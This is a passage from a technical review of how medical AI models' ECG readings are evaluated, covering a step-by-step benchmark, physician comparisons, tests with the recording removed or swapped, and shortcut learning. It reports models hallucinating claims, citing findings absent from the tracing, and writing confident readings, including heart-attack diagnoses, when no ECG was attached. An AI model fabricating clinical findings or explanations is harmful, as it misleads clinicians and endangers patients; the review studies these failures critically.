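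An average error of 14 to 21 ms is weak evidence that a model measures the QRS complex at all, even though it is smaller than reading B's 24 ms. A model that wrote "94 ms" for every man in the normal sample from the 2009 guidelines (74 to 114 ms) would never be off by more than 20 ms. A fixed guess would do worse for patients with wide complexes, who are more common in MIMIC-IV-ECG, so average errors for those patients alone would be more informative.

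LuminaECG, Gao and colleagues' small model, had much lower errors of 0.43 beats per minute for the heart rate, 4.48 ms for the QRS duration and 8.97 ms for the PR interval. It learned from ECG images with coloured P waves, QRS complexes and T waves, paired with reports that contained measurements from the signal. This kind of training on measurements, which ECG-R1 lacked, seems to work. But if the same software supplied both the training measurements and the reference values, the model may also have learned to reproduce that software's errors.

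Gao and colleagues also report that Claude, GPT and the Qwen models hallucinated 63–72% of their claims, while Gemini 3.1 Pro omitted 64% of the findings. LuminaECG hallucinated 21% of its claims and omitted 21% of the findings. Across 11 urgent findings in PTB-XL, including atrial fibrillation, LuminaECG recovered 50.8%, compared with 9.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, 7.6% for GPT-5.4 and 5.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

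These low figures may partly reflect how Gao and colleagues matched the models' wording to the labels. By their count, ECG-R1 recovered only 1.1% of the urgent findings in MIMIC-IV-ECG, while Jin and colleagues had reported a diagnosis accuracy of about 80% for the same model on ECGs from the same collection. The two studies counted different things, but the model's ability alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The errors in heart rate and intervals are easier to interpret because they are measured by comparing one number with another. No published study appears to have tested the strongest general models released since August 2026 in this way.

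## Examining the model one step at a time

Code that checks an explanation can test only the findings the model mentions. If a model writes "complete left bundle branch block, with a wide QRS complex", the code can check that one safe claim, but not whether the model could also have named the leads with the notches. An examiner can test this by asking about each finding in turn.

Oh and colleagues published an exam of this kind, ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark, in March 2026 and have since revised it. It has more than 6,400 cases covering 17 diagnoses. Each case is a chain of multiple-choice questions about one ECG and one possible diagnosis, and the answer key comes from measurements of the signal.

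### An answer key built from the signal

A neural network first marks the P waves, QRS complexes and T waves in each lead, and a set of rules corrects its output. One rule searches the gaps between beats for P waves that the network missed. Another accepts a wave only if it appears at the same time in at least four of the 12 leads. The program then measures the wave globally, which is the method preferred in the 2009 guidelines.

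The program turns these measurements into findings. For example, it records a PR interval above 200 ms in most beats as "prolonged PR interval". It then follows the logic diagram for each diagnosis and records its path, which becomes the chain of questions.

Oh and colleagues kept only ECGs for which the program's diagnosis matched the human label. For each diagnosis, they aimed for 100 ECGs with the condition and 100 without it from both PTB-XL and MIMIC-IV-ECG, spread evenly over the possible paths. Rare conditions fell short of that target. PTB-XL supplied only three positive cases of second-degree AV block, in which some impulses from the atria fail to reach the ventricles. Three internal medicine specialists checked 143 cases, and Oh and colleagues reviewed the path for every case.

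The published test of the wave detection gives little evidence about whether the measurements are precise enough. On a separate set of ECGs with expert annotations, the program detected every QRS complex, with no false detections. But a boundary counted as correct if it fell within 150 ms of the expert's. A normal QRS complex lasts 70 to 100 ms, so the program could have marked the end of one late by the complex's full duration and still been counted as correct. The exam requires a prolonged QRS duration to be placed in a range 10 ms wide.

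A match with a label may also be weaker evidence of agreement with a human for MIMIC-IV-ECG than for PTB-XL. The 2023 release of MIMIC-IV-ECG lacks the cardiologists' text, so some of the matched labels may have come from another program.

Borderline and ambiguous cases were also removed by hand. This makes the reference answers more reliable, but it makes the test easier than ordinary practice, where many ECGs are borderline. A model's scores here are therefore probably higher than they would be on unselected ECGs, and they do not show whether the model expresses uncertainty when it should.

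### Four steps for each finding

The exam starts with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the ECG suggests complete left bundle branch block. Whether or not the model answers correctly, the model then goes through four steps for each finding on the path.

1. **Criterion selection.** The model picks the criterion that a reader should evaluate for this diagnosis. Some wrong options come from the same category as the right one, such as a normal PR interval beside a prolonged one. Others are findings that this ECG does show but that are irrelevant to the diagnosis.
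2. **Finding identification.** The model states whether the finding is present, for example whether the QRS duration is prolonged.
3. **Grounding.** The model picks the leads, the time segment, the range of the measured value, or some combination of these.
4. **Diagnostic decision.** The model confirms the diagnosis, rejects it, or answers that further findings are required.

A model can answer the first question from textbook knowledge. The second and third depend on the recording, and the fourth tests deduction. The fullest path to complete left bundle branch block includes four findings, with 19 questions after the opening one. In the March version, the average case had about eight turns.

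Gemini 3 Flash, a general model from Google, checks each answer against the key. This is a much narrower task than scoring a whole reading with a rubric, because the right option is already known.

### How the scores work

Oh and colleagues report five scores:

- Initial accuracy is the share of opening questions that the model answers correctly.
- Hard completion is the share of cases in which it gets every graded step right.
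- Soft completion is a more lenient count of completed chains, so it is never lower than hard completion.
- Depth is the average number of steps, from 0 to 4, that the model gets through for each finding.
- Accuracy given the correct reasoning is the share of final decisions the model gets right after the exam has supplied the correct answers to all earlier steps.

Depth gives partial credit. If a finding has two grounding questions, each is worth half a point. The questions on a finding stop after the first wrong answer. The exam then gives the model the correct answers and moves on to the next finding, so a mistake on one finding does not lower the scores on later ones.

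The authors illustrate this with an imagined model and a case of left bundle branch block.

| Finding | Grounding questions | What the model does | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolonged QRS duration | Segment, value | Passes steps 1 and 2 and finds the segment, but picks the wrong range | 1 + 1 + ½ = 2.5 |
| Dominant S waves in V1 and V2 | Segment | Passes all four steps | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 |
| Single upward QRS complex without a Q wave in the lateral leads | Leads, segment | Picks the right criterion, but answers that the finding is absent | 1 |
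| Notched R waves in the lateral leads | Leads, segment | Passes steps 1 and 2, but picks the wrong leads | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |

The average is (2.5 + 4 + 1 + 2) ÷ 4 = 2.375. Reading B's two errors would produce the first and last scores. A model that made these errors would correctly call the QRS duration prolonged but then choose the range above 160 ms. It would also confirm that there are notches but place them in I and aVL.

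The published depth scores pool the findings from all cases, so a case with four findings counts four times as much as a case with one. A model can also score fairly high through knowledge of cardiology alone. If it always chose the right criterion and then tossed a coin to decide whether the finding was present, it would average at least 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

### What the models scored

In the revised version, ECG-R1 (Jin and colleagues' model, after reinforcement learning) got the diagnosis right in 85.86% of PTB-XL cases (initial accuracy) and completed the chain in 6.42% (hard completion).

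The table gives the March 2026 results on PTB-XL for 11 of the 19 models. The revised figures for GEM, ECG-R1 and Gemini 3 Flash are within three points of those in the table, both for initial accuracy and for accuracy given the correct reasoning.

| Model | Initial accuracy (%) | Accuracy given the correct reasoning (%) | Completion (%) | Depth (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 80.93 | 35.18 | 5.45 | 1.24 |
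| GEM | 84.37 | 65.66 | 6.13 | 1.34 |
| ECG-R1 | 85.41 | 22.70 | 5.90 | 1.79 |
| OpenTSLM | 54.77 | 37.58 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Hulu-Med-32B | 57.49 | 99.42 | 3.21 | 1.62 |
| MedGemma-27B | 55.19 | 76.46 | 1.20 | 1.51 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.73 | 89.46 | 5.71 | 1.63 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 56.84 | 91.21 | 4.47 | 1.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.12 | 86.87 | 3.44 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.86 | 91.76 | 6.26 | 2.09 |
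| GPT-5.2 | 67.80 | 85.70 | 5.84 | 1.97 |

PULSE, GEM and ECG-R1 were far ahead on the diagnosis. The general and medical models were closer to guessing than they appear from their percentages, because 1,707 of the 3,084 PTB-XL cases in the March version were negative. A model that always answered "no" would have scored 55%, about the same as MedGemma and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

That advantage almost disappeared in the chains. ECG-R1's initial accuracy was 26 points higher than Qwen3-VL-32B's, but it completed only 5.90% of the chains, compared with 5.71% for Qwen3-VL-32B. Gemini 3 Flash got further than ECG-R1 through the steps for each finding, on average, even though it got many more diagnoses wrong. The results on MIMIC-IV-ECG were similar, and no model completed more than 6% of the chains.

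The ECG-specific models may also have been trained or tuned on some of these recordings. The March version used 2,868 different ECGs from PTB-XL, but the part that Wagner and colleagues recommend for testing contains only about 2,180, so at least about 690 must come from parts that developers normally use for training or tuning. Earlier exposure to a recording would help most with the diagnosis, since that is what the labels contain.

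A program that answered every question at random had an initial accuracy of 49.65% on PTB-XL, completed 0.24% of the chains and reached a depth of 0.32. ECG-R1 completed 6.42%, about 27 times the random rate, so most of its completed chains were not lucky guesses.

### Two physicians take the same exam

To check that people could pass the exam, Oh and colleagues had two physicians, a general practitioner and a board-certified specialist in internal medicine, answer the same questions as the models without seeing the answer key. The researchers chose one case for each path, 73 from PTB-XL and 74 from MIMIC-IV-ECG, and ran three models on the same cases.

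| | Initial accuracy, PTB-XL (%) | Hard completion, PTB-XL (%) | Initial accuracy, MIMIC-IV-ECG (%) | Hard completion, MIMIC-IV-ECG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 79.45 | 2.74 | 75.68 | 4.05 |
| ECG-R1 | 84.93 | 8.22 | 74.32 | 6.76 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.12 | 6.85 | 60.81 | 6.76 |
| General practitioner | 86.30 | 56.16 | 81.08 | 51.35 |
| Specialist | 86.30 | 71.23 | 81.08 | 75.68 |

The comparison between ECG-R1 and the specialist on PTB-XL is the clearest result in the benchmark. ECG-R1 got 62 of the 73 diagnoses right and the specialist got 63, so a test of diagnostic accuracy alone would have shown almost no difference between them. But ECG-R1 completed six chains, while the specialist completed 52.

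Soft completion made little difference. It raised the models' rates by less than three points, with no change for ECG-R1, and the physicians' rates by up to seven.

Two physicians are too few to establish how well doctors in general would do, and neither was a cardiologist. Their scores differed by 15 points on PTB-XL and 24 on MIMIC-IV-ECG. With 73 cases, chance could move the specialist's 71% by about ten points in either direction. Choosing one case per path also gives unusual presentations more weight than they have in a clinic. But these limitations could not plausibly account for the gap between 52 chains and six, and the physicians' results show that a person can answer the questions from the plotted ECG.

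### Which questions the models got wrong

Scores for each type of question show where the chains broke. These are for the 73 cases from PTB-XL.

| Question | GEM (%) | ECG-R1 (%) | Gemini 3 Flash (%) | General practitioner (%) | Specialist (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which criterion matters? | 60.4 | 85.2 | 96.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Is the finding present? | 63.7 | 73.1 | 61.0 | 89.6 | 93.4 |
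| Which leads show it? | 48.8 | 53.7 | 68.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| In which time segment? | 27.5 | 25.7 | 53.3 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| What is the value? | 26.2 | 29.9 | 36.4 | 95.3 | 100.0 |
| Is the diagnosis settled? | 33.0 | 35.7 | 67.0 | 86.8 | 92.3 |

Gemini 3 Flash identified what to look for almost as well as the physicians, but was right only 61% of the time about whether the finding was there. Its depth of 1.86 on these cases doesn't show this gap. The first two questions contribute 0.96 + 0.96 × 0.61 = 1.55 of that depth, and the 0.96 from the first question reflects textbook knowledge.

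ECG-R1 was better than Gemini at recognising that a finding was present and much worse at locating it. The exam offers five ranges for a prolonged QRS duration, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time. Across all required measurements, ECG-R1 chose the right range 29.9% of the time and GEM 26.2%. Jin and colleagues had trained ECG-R1 to write such measurements, using 30,000 explanations full of intervals in milliseconds.

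The physicians' answers also help settle the doubt about the answer key. They chose the same range as the program for 92.6% to 100% of values across the two collections, even though some ranges are only a quarter of a millimetre wide on standard ECG paper. This agreement is much better evidence that the measurements are right than a test with a tolerance of 150 ms.

The low scores on time segments may result from how ECG-specific models are trained. Developers train them to write readings, which say that an R wave is notched in V6 but don't give the seconds at which the notch occurs. ECG-R1 might detect a notch and use it, yet be unable to match it to a segment of the tracing. That would be a limitation for a doctor who wants to check the notch, but it would not mean that the model had not used it. The exam measures grounding and deduction, but it doesn't show whether the model's reading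 is faithful.

The scores support the conclusion that the models get a general impression from the ECG but cannot reliably locate or measure the details. Oh and colleagues go further in the March version, concluding that current models bypass visual interpretation. That is too strong, because ECG-R1 could hardly reach 86% on a nearly balanced set of cases without using some information from the recording, and its initial accuracy fell to about chance when it was given no ECG or the wrong one.

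### How errors compound

Hard completion is a severe measure, since one wrong answer fails the whole case. If a reader is right 95% of the time at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of completing a chain of 11 steps is

0.95¹¹ = 0.57

A reader who makes few mistakes can therefore fail four cases in ten. On chains of that length, the specialist's 71% would correspond to getting about 97% of steps right. A completion score of 6% does not mean being wrong 94% of the time.

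Compounding affected the physicians and the models equally, however, so it cannot explain the difference between them. The full path to left bundle branch block shows how much accuracy at each step matters. It has four questions about criteria, four about presence, two about leads, four about segments and one about a value, plus four decisions. If the answers were independent and the rates in the table applied to each question, the specialist would complete the path 54% of the time and ECG-R1 about once in a million attempts. Even if ECG-R1 got everything but the segments and the value right, its chance of completing the path would be 0.257⁴ × 0.299, or about 0.13%.

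ECG-R1 actually completed six of the 73 chains, so its answers cannot be independent. Its correct answers probably cluster in certain cases, such as those with short paths. Its average accuracy per question therefore cannot predict its completion rate, but it does show where the problem is.

### Do the answer options matter?

Multiple-choice options can help a model or mislead it. For example, a model might measure a QRS duration correctly and then pick the wrong letter. Oh and colleagues therefore ran a free-form version in which GEM, ECG-R1 and Gemini 3 Flash had to write the time segment and the value themselves.

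A value was correct if it fell in the valid range. A time segment was correct if its overlap with a true segment, divided by the total time the two cover, was at least 0.5. For example, if the notch lies in a segment from 2.0 to 3.0 seconds and the model's answer is 2.25 to 3.25, the overlap is 0.75 seconds and the total is 1.25 seconds, so the answer passes with a score of 0.6. An answer of 2.5 to 3.5 scores 0.33 and fails.

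Without answer options, ECG-R1 completed 5.84% of the PTB-XL chains, compared with 6.42% with them. Gemini 3 Flash completed 6.32% and GEM 4.22%. The options therefore did not cause the low completion rates. They also do not seem to have given away many answers, since removing them would then have lowered completion much more.

### Shortcuts, and the option "further findings are required"

The exam counts an early diagnosis as a mistake, although the paper concedes that clinicians often take shortcuts. For greater fairness, every model was instructed to follow textbook criteria, finalise a diagnosis only on sufficient evidence, and otherwise state that further findings were required.

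The objection is partly plausible for Gemini 3 Flash. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 182 decisions in the 73 PTB-XL cases, of which 73 were final. Gemini got 69 of the final decisions right but apparently only about half of the other 109, where the right answer was that more findings were needed. Much of its failure to complete chains could come from committing to a diagnosis too soon, which a busy cardiologist might also do. But a preference for shortcuts cannot explain why Gemini picked the wrong range for nearly two thirds of the values, because each of those questions involves a single measurement, with no steps to skip.

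The same answer option produced the benchmark's most surprising result when models were given the correct answer to every earlier step. Most general models then made the right final decision, and Hulu-Med-32B's score rose from 57.49% to 99.42%, but ECG-R1's fell from about 86% to about 23%. In March 2026, Oh and colleagues interpreted this fall, and a similar one for PULSE, as a sign that ECG-specific models had learned to link overall patterns to diagnoses without learning valid clinical reasoning.

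The final question has three possible answers, and the random program got 33.70% right. A model that merely failed to follow the reasoning should also score about a third. ECG-R1 scored well below that, which suggests it was biased toward a particular wrong answer.

The revised version identifies that answer as "further findings are required". When ECG-R1 was allowed to answer only "yes" or "no", it was right about 90% of the time. Even then, it sometimes wrote the forbidden phrase, in as many as 18.3% of its responses in one group of cases from MIMIC-IV-ECG. So ECG-R1 could usually identify which answer the evidence supported, but it often gave neither "yes" nor "no" when the third answer was allowed.

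According to the paper, attributing the whole gap to one option or one wording would require a controlled test of different prompts. The figures for single decisions support that caution. ECG-R1 apparently got fewer than half of the earlier decisions right, where "further findings are required" was the correct answer, so it did not choose that option every time. Its use of the phrase seems to depend little on how much evidence it has, which is still a fault of deduction, though a milder one than an inability to reason from findings.

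The general practitioner had some of the same trouble. Given the correct reasoning on PTB-XL, this physician made the right final decision in 72.60% of cases, compared with an initial accuracy of 86.30%. Doctors can evidently disagree with the logic diagrams' criteria for sufficient evidence.

The problem also lowers ECG-R1's completion rate. A chain is complete only if the model gets the final decision right after answering every earlier question correctly, which is almost the same situation as in the test with supplied reasoning. ECG-R1 could therefore hardly complete more than about 23% of chains, however well it read the waveforms. A yes-or-no final question would probably raise its score. Gemini 3 Flash did not have this limit, since it got 91.96% of final decisions right in the revised version, but it still completed only about 6% of chains. Hesitation at the final decision therefore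 explains part of ECG-R1's result but very little of the general pattern.

### Newer models and newer training methods

The most recent models in the benchmark, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, date from December 2025. No published study appears to have tested a later model on the whole exam, so the completion rates are for models about a year old.

Later general models are better at the diagnosis. *ECG-RSI* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash on three sets of single-choice ECG questions in October 2026. Both scored between 56% and 60% on each set, while ECG-R1 scored between 38% and 47%. On one of the sets, CSN, ECG-R1 scored 44.87%, about half the 90.4% that Jin and colleagues had reported. The two teams may have used different images, prompts or cases. Whatever the cause, ECG-R1's high accuracy in the step-by-step exam may not carry over to other conditions.

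There is less evidence on whether newer models can measure ECGs accurately. In August 2026, Gao and colleagues found average errors of 14 to 21 ms for the best general models, which would often put a QRS duration outside the correct 10 ms range.

*Holtercare-Bench* (Xie, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested timing on much longer recordings, of 13 to 24 hours, and found a similar weakness in two small general models that received the recordings as text. GPT-5-mini correctly answered whether an abnormality was present 76.31% of the time and when it occurred 33.54% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 51.63% and 31.71% on the same questions. The skill seems to be at least partly trainable, since fine-tuning on such recordings raised the timing score of Phi-4-mini, a small open model, from 33.23% to 63.41%.

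Two recent approaches try to tie ECG-specific models more closely to the details of the signal. *ECG-RSI* edits a waveform, for example by lengthening the PR interval, and then remeasures it. It accepts the new ECG only if the intended feature changed and the protected ones stayed within set limits, and it bases the question and answer on the new measurements. The model is trained on pairs of ECGs that differ in one finding, so it cannot get both right from the overall pattern. Three rounds of this method raised the average accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on four question sets from 34.57% to 56.04%.

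The other approach changes how the recording reaches the language model. Agarwal, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *LEAP-LLM* that existing models often blend the leads together before the language model receives them. Their November 2026 design produces one summary for each lead and one for each moment in time, and the question determines what goes into both. In principle, this keeps the information needed to place a notch in V6 rather than lead I. The model scored 3.4 points higher than the best earlier ECG-specific model on G12EC, a set of multiple-choice questions.

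Both teams cite the step-by-step benchmark, but their main results are scores for final answers. Those scores do not measure whether the models have become better at naming the leads, the segment and the value. ECG-R1 failed at this even though its diagnoses were nearly as good as the specialist's.

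## Removing or swapping the recording

When Claude Opus 4.5 cited QS complexes that were not in the ECG, it had either misread the tracing or made up a reason to fit its diagnosis. If it mistook part of the tracing for a QS complex, it should stop citing QS complexes once that part is gone from the recording, but if it made them up to fit the diagnosis, it should keep citing them as long as it gives the same diagnosis.

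Only an intervention can distinguish a faithful reading from an unfaithful one. The researcher changes the input, keeps everything else the same, and compares the answers. The crudest method is to remove the whole recording or replace it with another patient's, which tests whether the model uses the ECG at all. Changing one feature, such as the width of the QRS complex, can show which part of the ECG the model uses. Almost all the published work on ECG readings uses the crude method.

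### The exam without the ECG, and with the wrong one

Oh and colleagues reran their step-by-step exam on GEM, ECG-R1 (the version after reinforcement learning) and Gemini 3 Flash, with the same questions and scoring. In one run they withheld the ECG, and in another they replaced it with one from a case with a different diagnosis. These are the results for PTB-XL.

| Model | Score | Right ECG | No ECG | Wrong ECG |
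|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | Initial accuracy (%) | 84.40 | 55.35 | 54.90 |
| GEM | Hard completion (%) | 4.35 | 2.17 | 1.82 |
| GEM | Depth (0–4) | 1.34 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| ECG-R1 | Initial accuracy (%) | 85.86 | 50.06 | 54.15 |
| ECG-R1 | Hard completion (%) | 6.42 | 0.39 | 3.44 |
| ECG-R1 | Depth (0–4) | 1.79 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Initial accuracy (%) | 63.72 | 55.12 | 55.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Hard completion (%) | 6.84 | 2.50 | 5.35 |
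| Gemini 3 Flash | Depth (0–4) | 2.08 | 1.88 | 1.85 |

ECG-R1's initial accuracy fell by 36 points without the ECG and by 32 with the wrong one. GEM's fell by about 29 in both cases, so both models' diagnoses clearly depend on the recording. Gemini lost only eight or nine points, but it was not far above chance even with the correct ECG. On MIMIC-IV-ECG, all three models dropped to between 50% and 52%.

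Without the ECG, GEM very probably answered "no" every time. It scored 55.35%, exactly what a model that always answered "no" would score. The match is also exact on MIMIC-IV-ECG, at 50.73%.

The scores with the wrong ECG are harder to interpret. The substitute will usually lack the condition in question, so a model that read it perfectly would answer "no" nearly every time and score about 55% too. The models scored 54% to 56%, which is consistent with either reading the substitute well or guessing. Scoring the answers against the substitute would help distinguish these, but Oh and colleagues report only the scores against the original.

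The same problem affects Gemini's completion rate and may make its results look worse than they are. Gemini completed about 211 chains with the right ECG and 165 with the wrong one. But if a case is about first-degree AV block (a long delay between the atria and the ventricles) and neither patient has it, a model that correctly sees a normal PR interval in the wrong ECG still gets the mark. Gemini completed about 77 chains without any ECG, which is probably a better guide to how many it can complete from the text alone.

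ECG-R1 also completed far more chains with the wrong ECG than with none. It had often trained without the image or the signal, but never without both at once, so withholding the ECG gave it an unfamiliar kind of input as well as less evidence. This may partly explain the difference.

### How much of the depth score needs an ECG

Across the three models and both collections, depth (the average number of steps completed per finding) kept 72% to 91% of its value when the correct ECG was missing. Oh and colleagues conclude that the models use the ECG only for an overall impression of the diagnosis, and that the correct image helps little once the exam requires a particular wave or measurement.

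Any reader should keep part of its depth score without the recording, because choosing the right criterion takes only textbook knowledge. Gemini nearly always chose correctly and would have reached a depth of about 1.5 by guessing everything else. It reached 1.88 without an ECG, so it could probably infer more than the criteria from the exam's text.

The questions about leads are one likely source. Their five options are the leads that show the finding plus others picked at random. For ST elevation in the inferior leads, the options could be II, III, aVF and two more, and anyone who knows which leads are inferior can answer without a tracing. The exam also gives the correct answers for each finding before moving on to the next. By the last finding for left bundle branch block, a model without an ECG has already read that the QRS complex is wide and the S waves are deep, so a notched R wave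 is a likely answer.

A survival rate of 90% therefore looks worse than it is, and the specialist's score gives a fairer comparison. The specialist reached a depth of 3.73 on the 73 PTB-XL cases. If this physician had scored 1.88 without an ECG, as Gemini did, half of the specialist's depth would also have survived. The right ECG would then have added nearly two steps for the specialist, compared with 0.2 for Gemini and 0.3 for GEM and ECG-R1. The conclusion that the models get little detail from the ECG still holds, but the percentages exaggerate it.

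Accuracy on each type of question, with and without the ECG, would be better evidence, but Oh and colleagues do not report it for these controls. With the right ECG, ECG-R1 picked the right time segment 25.7% of the time, close to chance, so the recording can hardly have helped it on these questions. Gemini picked the right segment 53.3% of the time, so "little benefit" may be too strong for that model, unless it could work out the answer from the options alone, for example because a T wave lasts longer than a QRS complex.

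No published study appears to have run these controls on a model newer than Gemini 3 Flash, which dates from December 2025.

### When the text already contains the findings

One part of the exam comes closer to testing faithfulness, although Oh and colleagues do not discuss it that way. The models receive the correct answers to every earlier step and only have to make the final decision. The text then contains all the findings they need, so a model that bases its diagnosis on findings should not need the image. The table shows the share of correct final decisions on PTB-XL.

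| Model | Right ECG (%) | No ECG (%) | Wrong ECG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 67.28 | 30.51 | 31.26 |
| ECG-R1 | 22.60 | 15.82 | 17.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.96 | 93.29 | 91.60 |

Gemini's decisions followed the findings in the text, whichever image came with them. GEM had the same correct findings in its prompt, but without the right ECG it made the right decision less than half as often and did no better than random answers. Much of its diagnosis must have come directly from the image rather than through the findings in the conversation. If GEM treats its own written findings the same way, its explanations are not faithful.

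That last step is an inference, since GEM did not write these findings. A missing or contradictory image may also have made GEM more likely to choose "further findings are required" out of caution rather than because it ignored the text. ECG-R1's scores are too low to support a conclusion, because it often chose that answer even with the right ECG.

Gemini reasons well from findings that someone else has checked, which is encouraging. But we can infer little from this about its own readings, because it was often wrong when it had to identify the findings itself.

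### Losing the image or the signal

GEM and ECG-R1 can take the same ECG as an image and as a signal, which allows a milder intervention. Jin and colleagues removed one and kept the other. The remaining input still contains the patient's ECG, so a model that can read both formats should perform almost as well.

When GEM had only the signal, its diagnosis accuracy fell by as much as 28.0%, which would take it from 74.70 to about 54, and its relevance score fell by up to 44.9%. ECG-R1 lost proportionally less whichever input was missing, and with only one input it still outscored GEM with both.

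ECG-R1 owes this stability to its training on examples with one input missing. Jin and colleagues also trained a version that always had both.

| Training | Accuracy with image and signal (%) | Accuracy with signal only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always both inputs | 81.99 | 36.77 |
| One input often missing | 80.29 | 77.91 |

The version that always had both inputs had evidently come to depend on the image, although the signal contained the same heartbeats. Its accuracy with both inputs did not reveal this dependence.

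Jin and colleagues then compared the reading each model wrote from the image alone with the one it wrote from the signal alone. ROUGE-L, which scores two texts from 0 to 1 based on the longest series of words they share in the same order, was 0.43 for GEM and 0.73 for ECG-R1. An embedding-based measure of similarity in meaning was 0.92 for GEM and 0.97 for ECG-R1.

Matching texts show that the model produces much the same reading from both inputs, but not that the reading is true. Readings A and B of the invented ECG have 40 and 41 words, of which 37 match in order, so their ROUGE-L is 0.91. That is well above ECG-R1's average, even though reading B gives the wrong QRS duration and puts the notches in the wrong leads.

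The measure of similarity in meaning is even less strict. The version of ECG-R1 that was always trained with both inputs also scored 0.92, though its accuracy from the signal alone was under 37%. Unless its readings from the image were about as inaccurate, many of the paired texts must have given different diagnoses and still been scored as close in meaning.

Comparing readings from different patients would be more informative. If ECG-R1's readings for two people with left bundle branch block also have a ROUGE-L of about 0.7, the agreement between image and signal mostly reflects stock text for that diagnosis. A much lower score would suggest that the shared wording comes from the individual recording. Jin and colleagues do not report this comparison.

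### Questions that a model can answer without the ECG

Withholding the ECG also shows how well a model can answer from the wording of the questions alone. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ELF*, tried this on ECG-QA-CoT, a set of questions about PTB-XL recordings. They trained a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, to answer from the signal and changed the input only during testing.

| Input | Accuracy (%) |
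|---|---|
| Question and ECG | 58.55 |
| Question only | 39.94 |
| Question and a signal of zeros | 39.78 |
| Question and random noise | 37.84 |

The model kept about two thirds of its accuracy without an ECG. Its question-only score was also higher than those of seven of the eight OpenTSLM variants that Han and colleagues list, all of which had the signal. A score of 38% on this set is therefore no evidence that a model can read an ECG. A model trained from the start on the text alone might do better than 39.94%, since this one was never trained without a recording.

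Some of the clues may come from the notes accompanying the recordings, which give the patient's demographics and can mention extra beats or a pacemaker. The remaining 19 points come from the recording, but Han and colleagues caution that such a drop does not by itself show that the model understands the signal.

*PhysioBench* (2026) includes the reverse control, giving models the ECG without the question. This generally changed scores less than pairing ECGs with the wrong questions, which substantially lowered most models' scores. The signal and the list of possible answers evidently contain much of the information needed to answer.

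General models can also write a reading when there is no ECG. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to describe an ECG and give a final diagnosis. The prompt said that one image was attached, but there was none. More than half of the replies gave an abnormal diagnosis, including ST-elevation myocardial infarction, a heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The rest were "normal" or gave no diagnosis, sometimes because Gemini had detected that the image was missing.

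The false statement about an attachment makes this a harsh test, though a failed upload could produce a similar situation in practice. Gemini can write a complete reading without an ECG, but this result does not show that it ignores an ECG when there is one. Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers with and without the image, and treating answers that hardly change as ungrounded. By that standard, the diagnoses of GEM and ECG-R1 depend on the recording.

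How researchers withhold the image can also affect the result. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored lower on medical and microscopy questions when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without comment. Researchers who tell a model that the ECG is missing could therefore underestimate how much it can answer from the text.

Changing the recording is informative only if a good reader would respond to the change, which makes small disturbances less useful than removal. Light noise, for example, would not change a cardiologist's reading, so a model that gives the same answer despite the noise may still be reading the ECG well.

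### Shortcuts that disappear along with the ECG

A model that depends on the recording can still rely on a shortcut, which is a feature that correlates with a diagnosis in the training data but has no medical connection to it. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) cites models for diagnosing pneumonia and dementia that relied on hospital identifiers or image quality.

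Suppose an emergency department used an ECG machine with a distinctive electrical hum mainly for patients with heart attacks. A model could learn the shortcut of diagnosing a heart attack from the hum, then cite ST elevation as the reason. Removing the ECG would also remove the hum, so accuracy would fall to chance, as ECG-R1's did. The controls above therefore cannot distinguish a model that uses the ST segment from one that uses the hum.

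Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, describe shortcuts in time-series models as under-explored. They tested their detection method on a general archive of time series, not on 12-lead ECGs. No published study appears to have searched for shortcuts in the language models that write ECG readings.

### Changing one feature

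A more precise test would change one feature and check both the diagnosis and the explanation. In the invented ECG with left bundle branch block, the QRS complex lasts 148 ms. The table shows what two imaginary models might write if a researcher shortened it to 132 ms, which still meets the 120 ms criterion, and then to 96 ms, which does not.

| QRS duration in the ECG | Model that measures the QRS complex and relies on it | Model that picks a diagnosis and adds a typical duration |
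|---|---|---|
| 148 ms (original) | 148 ms, complete left bundle branch block | 150 ms, complete left bundle branch block |
| 132 ms | 132 ms, complete left bundle branch block | 150 ms, complete left bundle branch block |
| 96 ms | 96 ms, no complete left bundle branch block | 150 ms and the same diagnosis, or 90 ms and a new one |

The second model could pass the test at 96 ms. If the narrower complex changed its overall impression, it would switch to another diagnosis and write a duration that fits that diagnosis. It would fail at 132 ms, because there the diagnosis should stay the same while the stated duration should change to match the recording.

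Other edits would test different parts of the explanation. If the researcher smoothed out the notches in V5 and V6 but left the R waves broad and slurred, the diagnosis should stay the same, because the 2009 criteria accept notched or slurred R waves. The explanation, however, should no longer mention notches. Adding a machine's hum should not change the diagnosis or the explanation, so this edit would directly test whether the model relies on the hum.

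Passing all of these tests would be good evidence that the model uses the features it cites. It would not prove that the explanation is complete, since the model could also be using something it never mentions.

Editing one feature of a heartbeat is difficult because the features are connected. Narrowing the QRS complex also shortens the time the R wave takes to peak, and shortens the QT interval unless the T wave stays where it was. An edit can also leave an unnatural join in the tracing, and a model might react to the join instead of the intended change.

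Most existing tools for editing ECGs work backward from a chosen model answer, searching for a change to the recording that produces it. In an example from *ExECG* (2026), an edit raised a classifier's probability of atrial fibrillation from 0.0005 to 0.7712. The edit introduced clinically relevant changes, but it also made the height of the waves vary in a way that atrial fibrillation does not explain, so it is unclear which change raised the probability.

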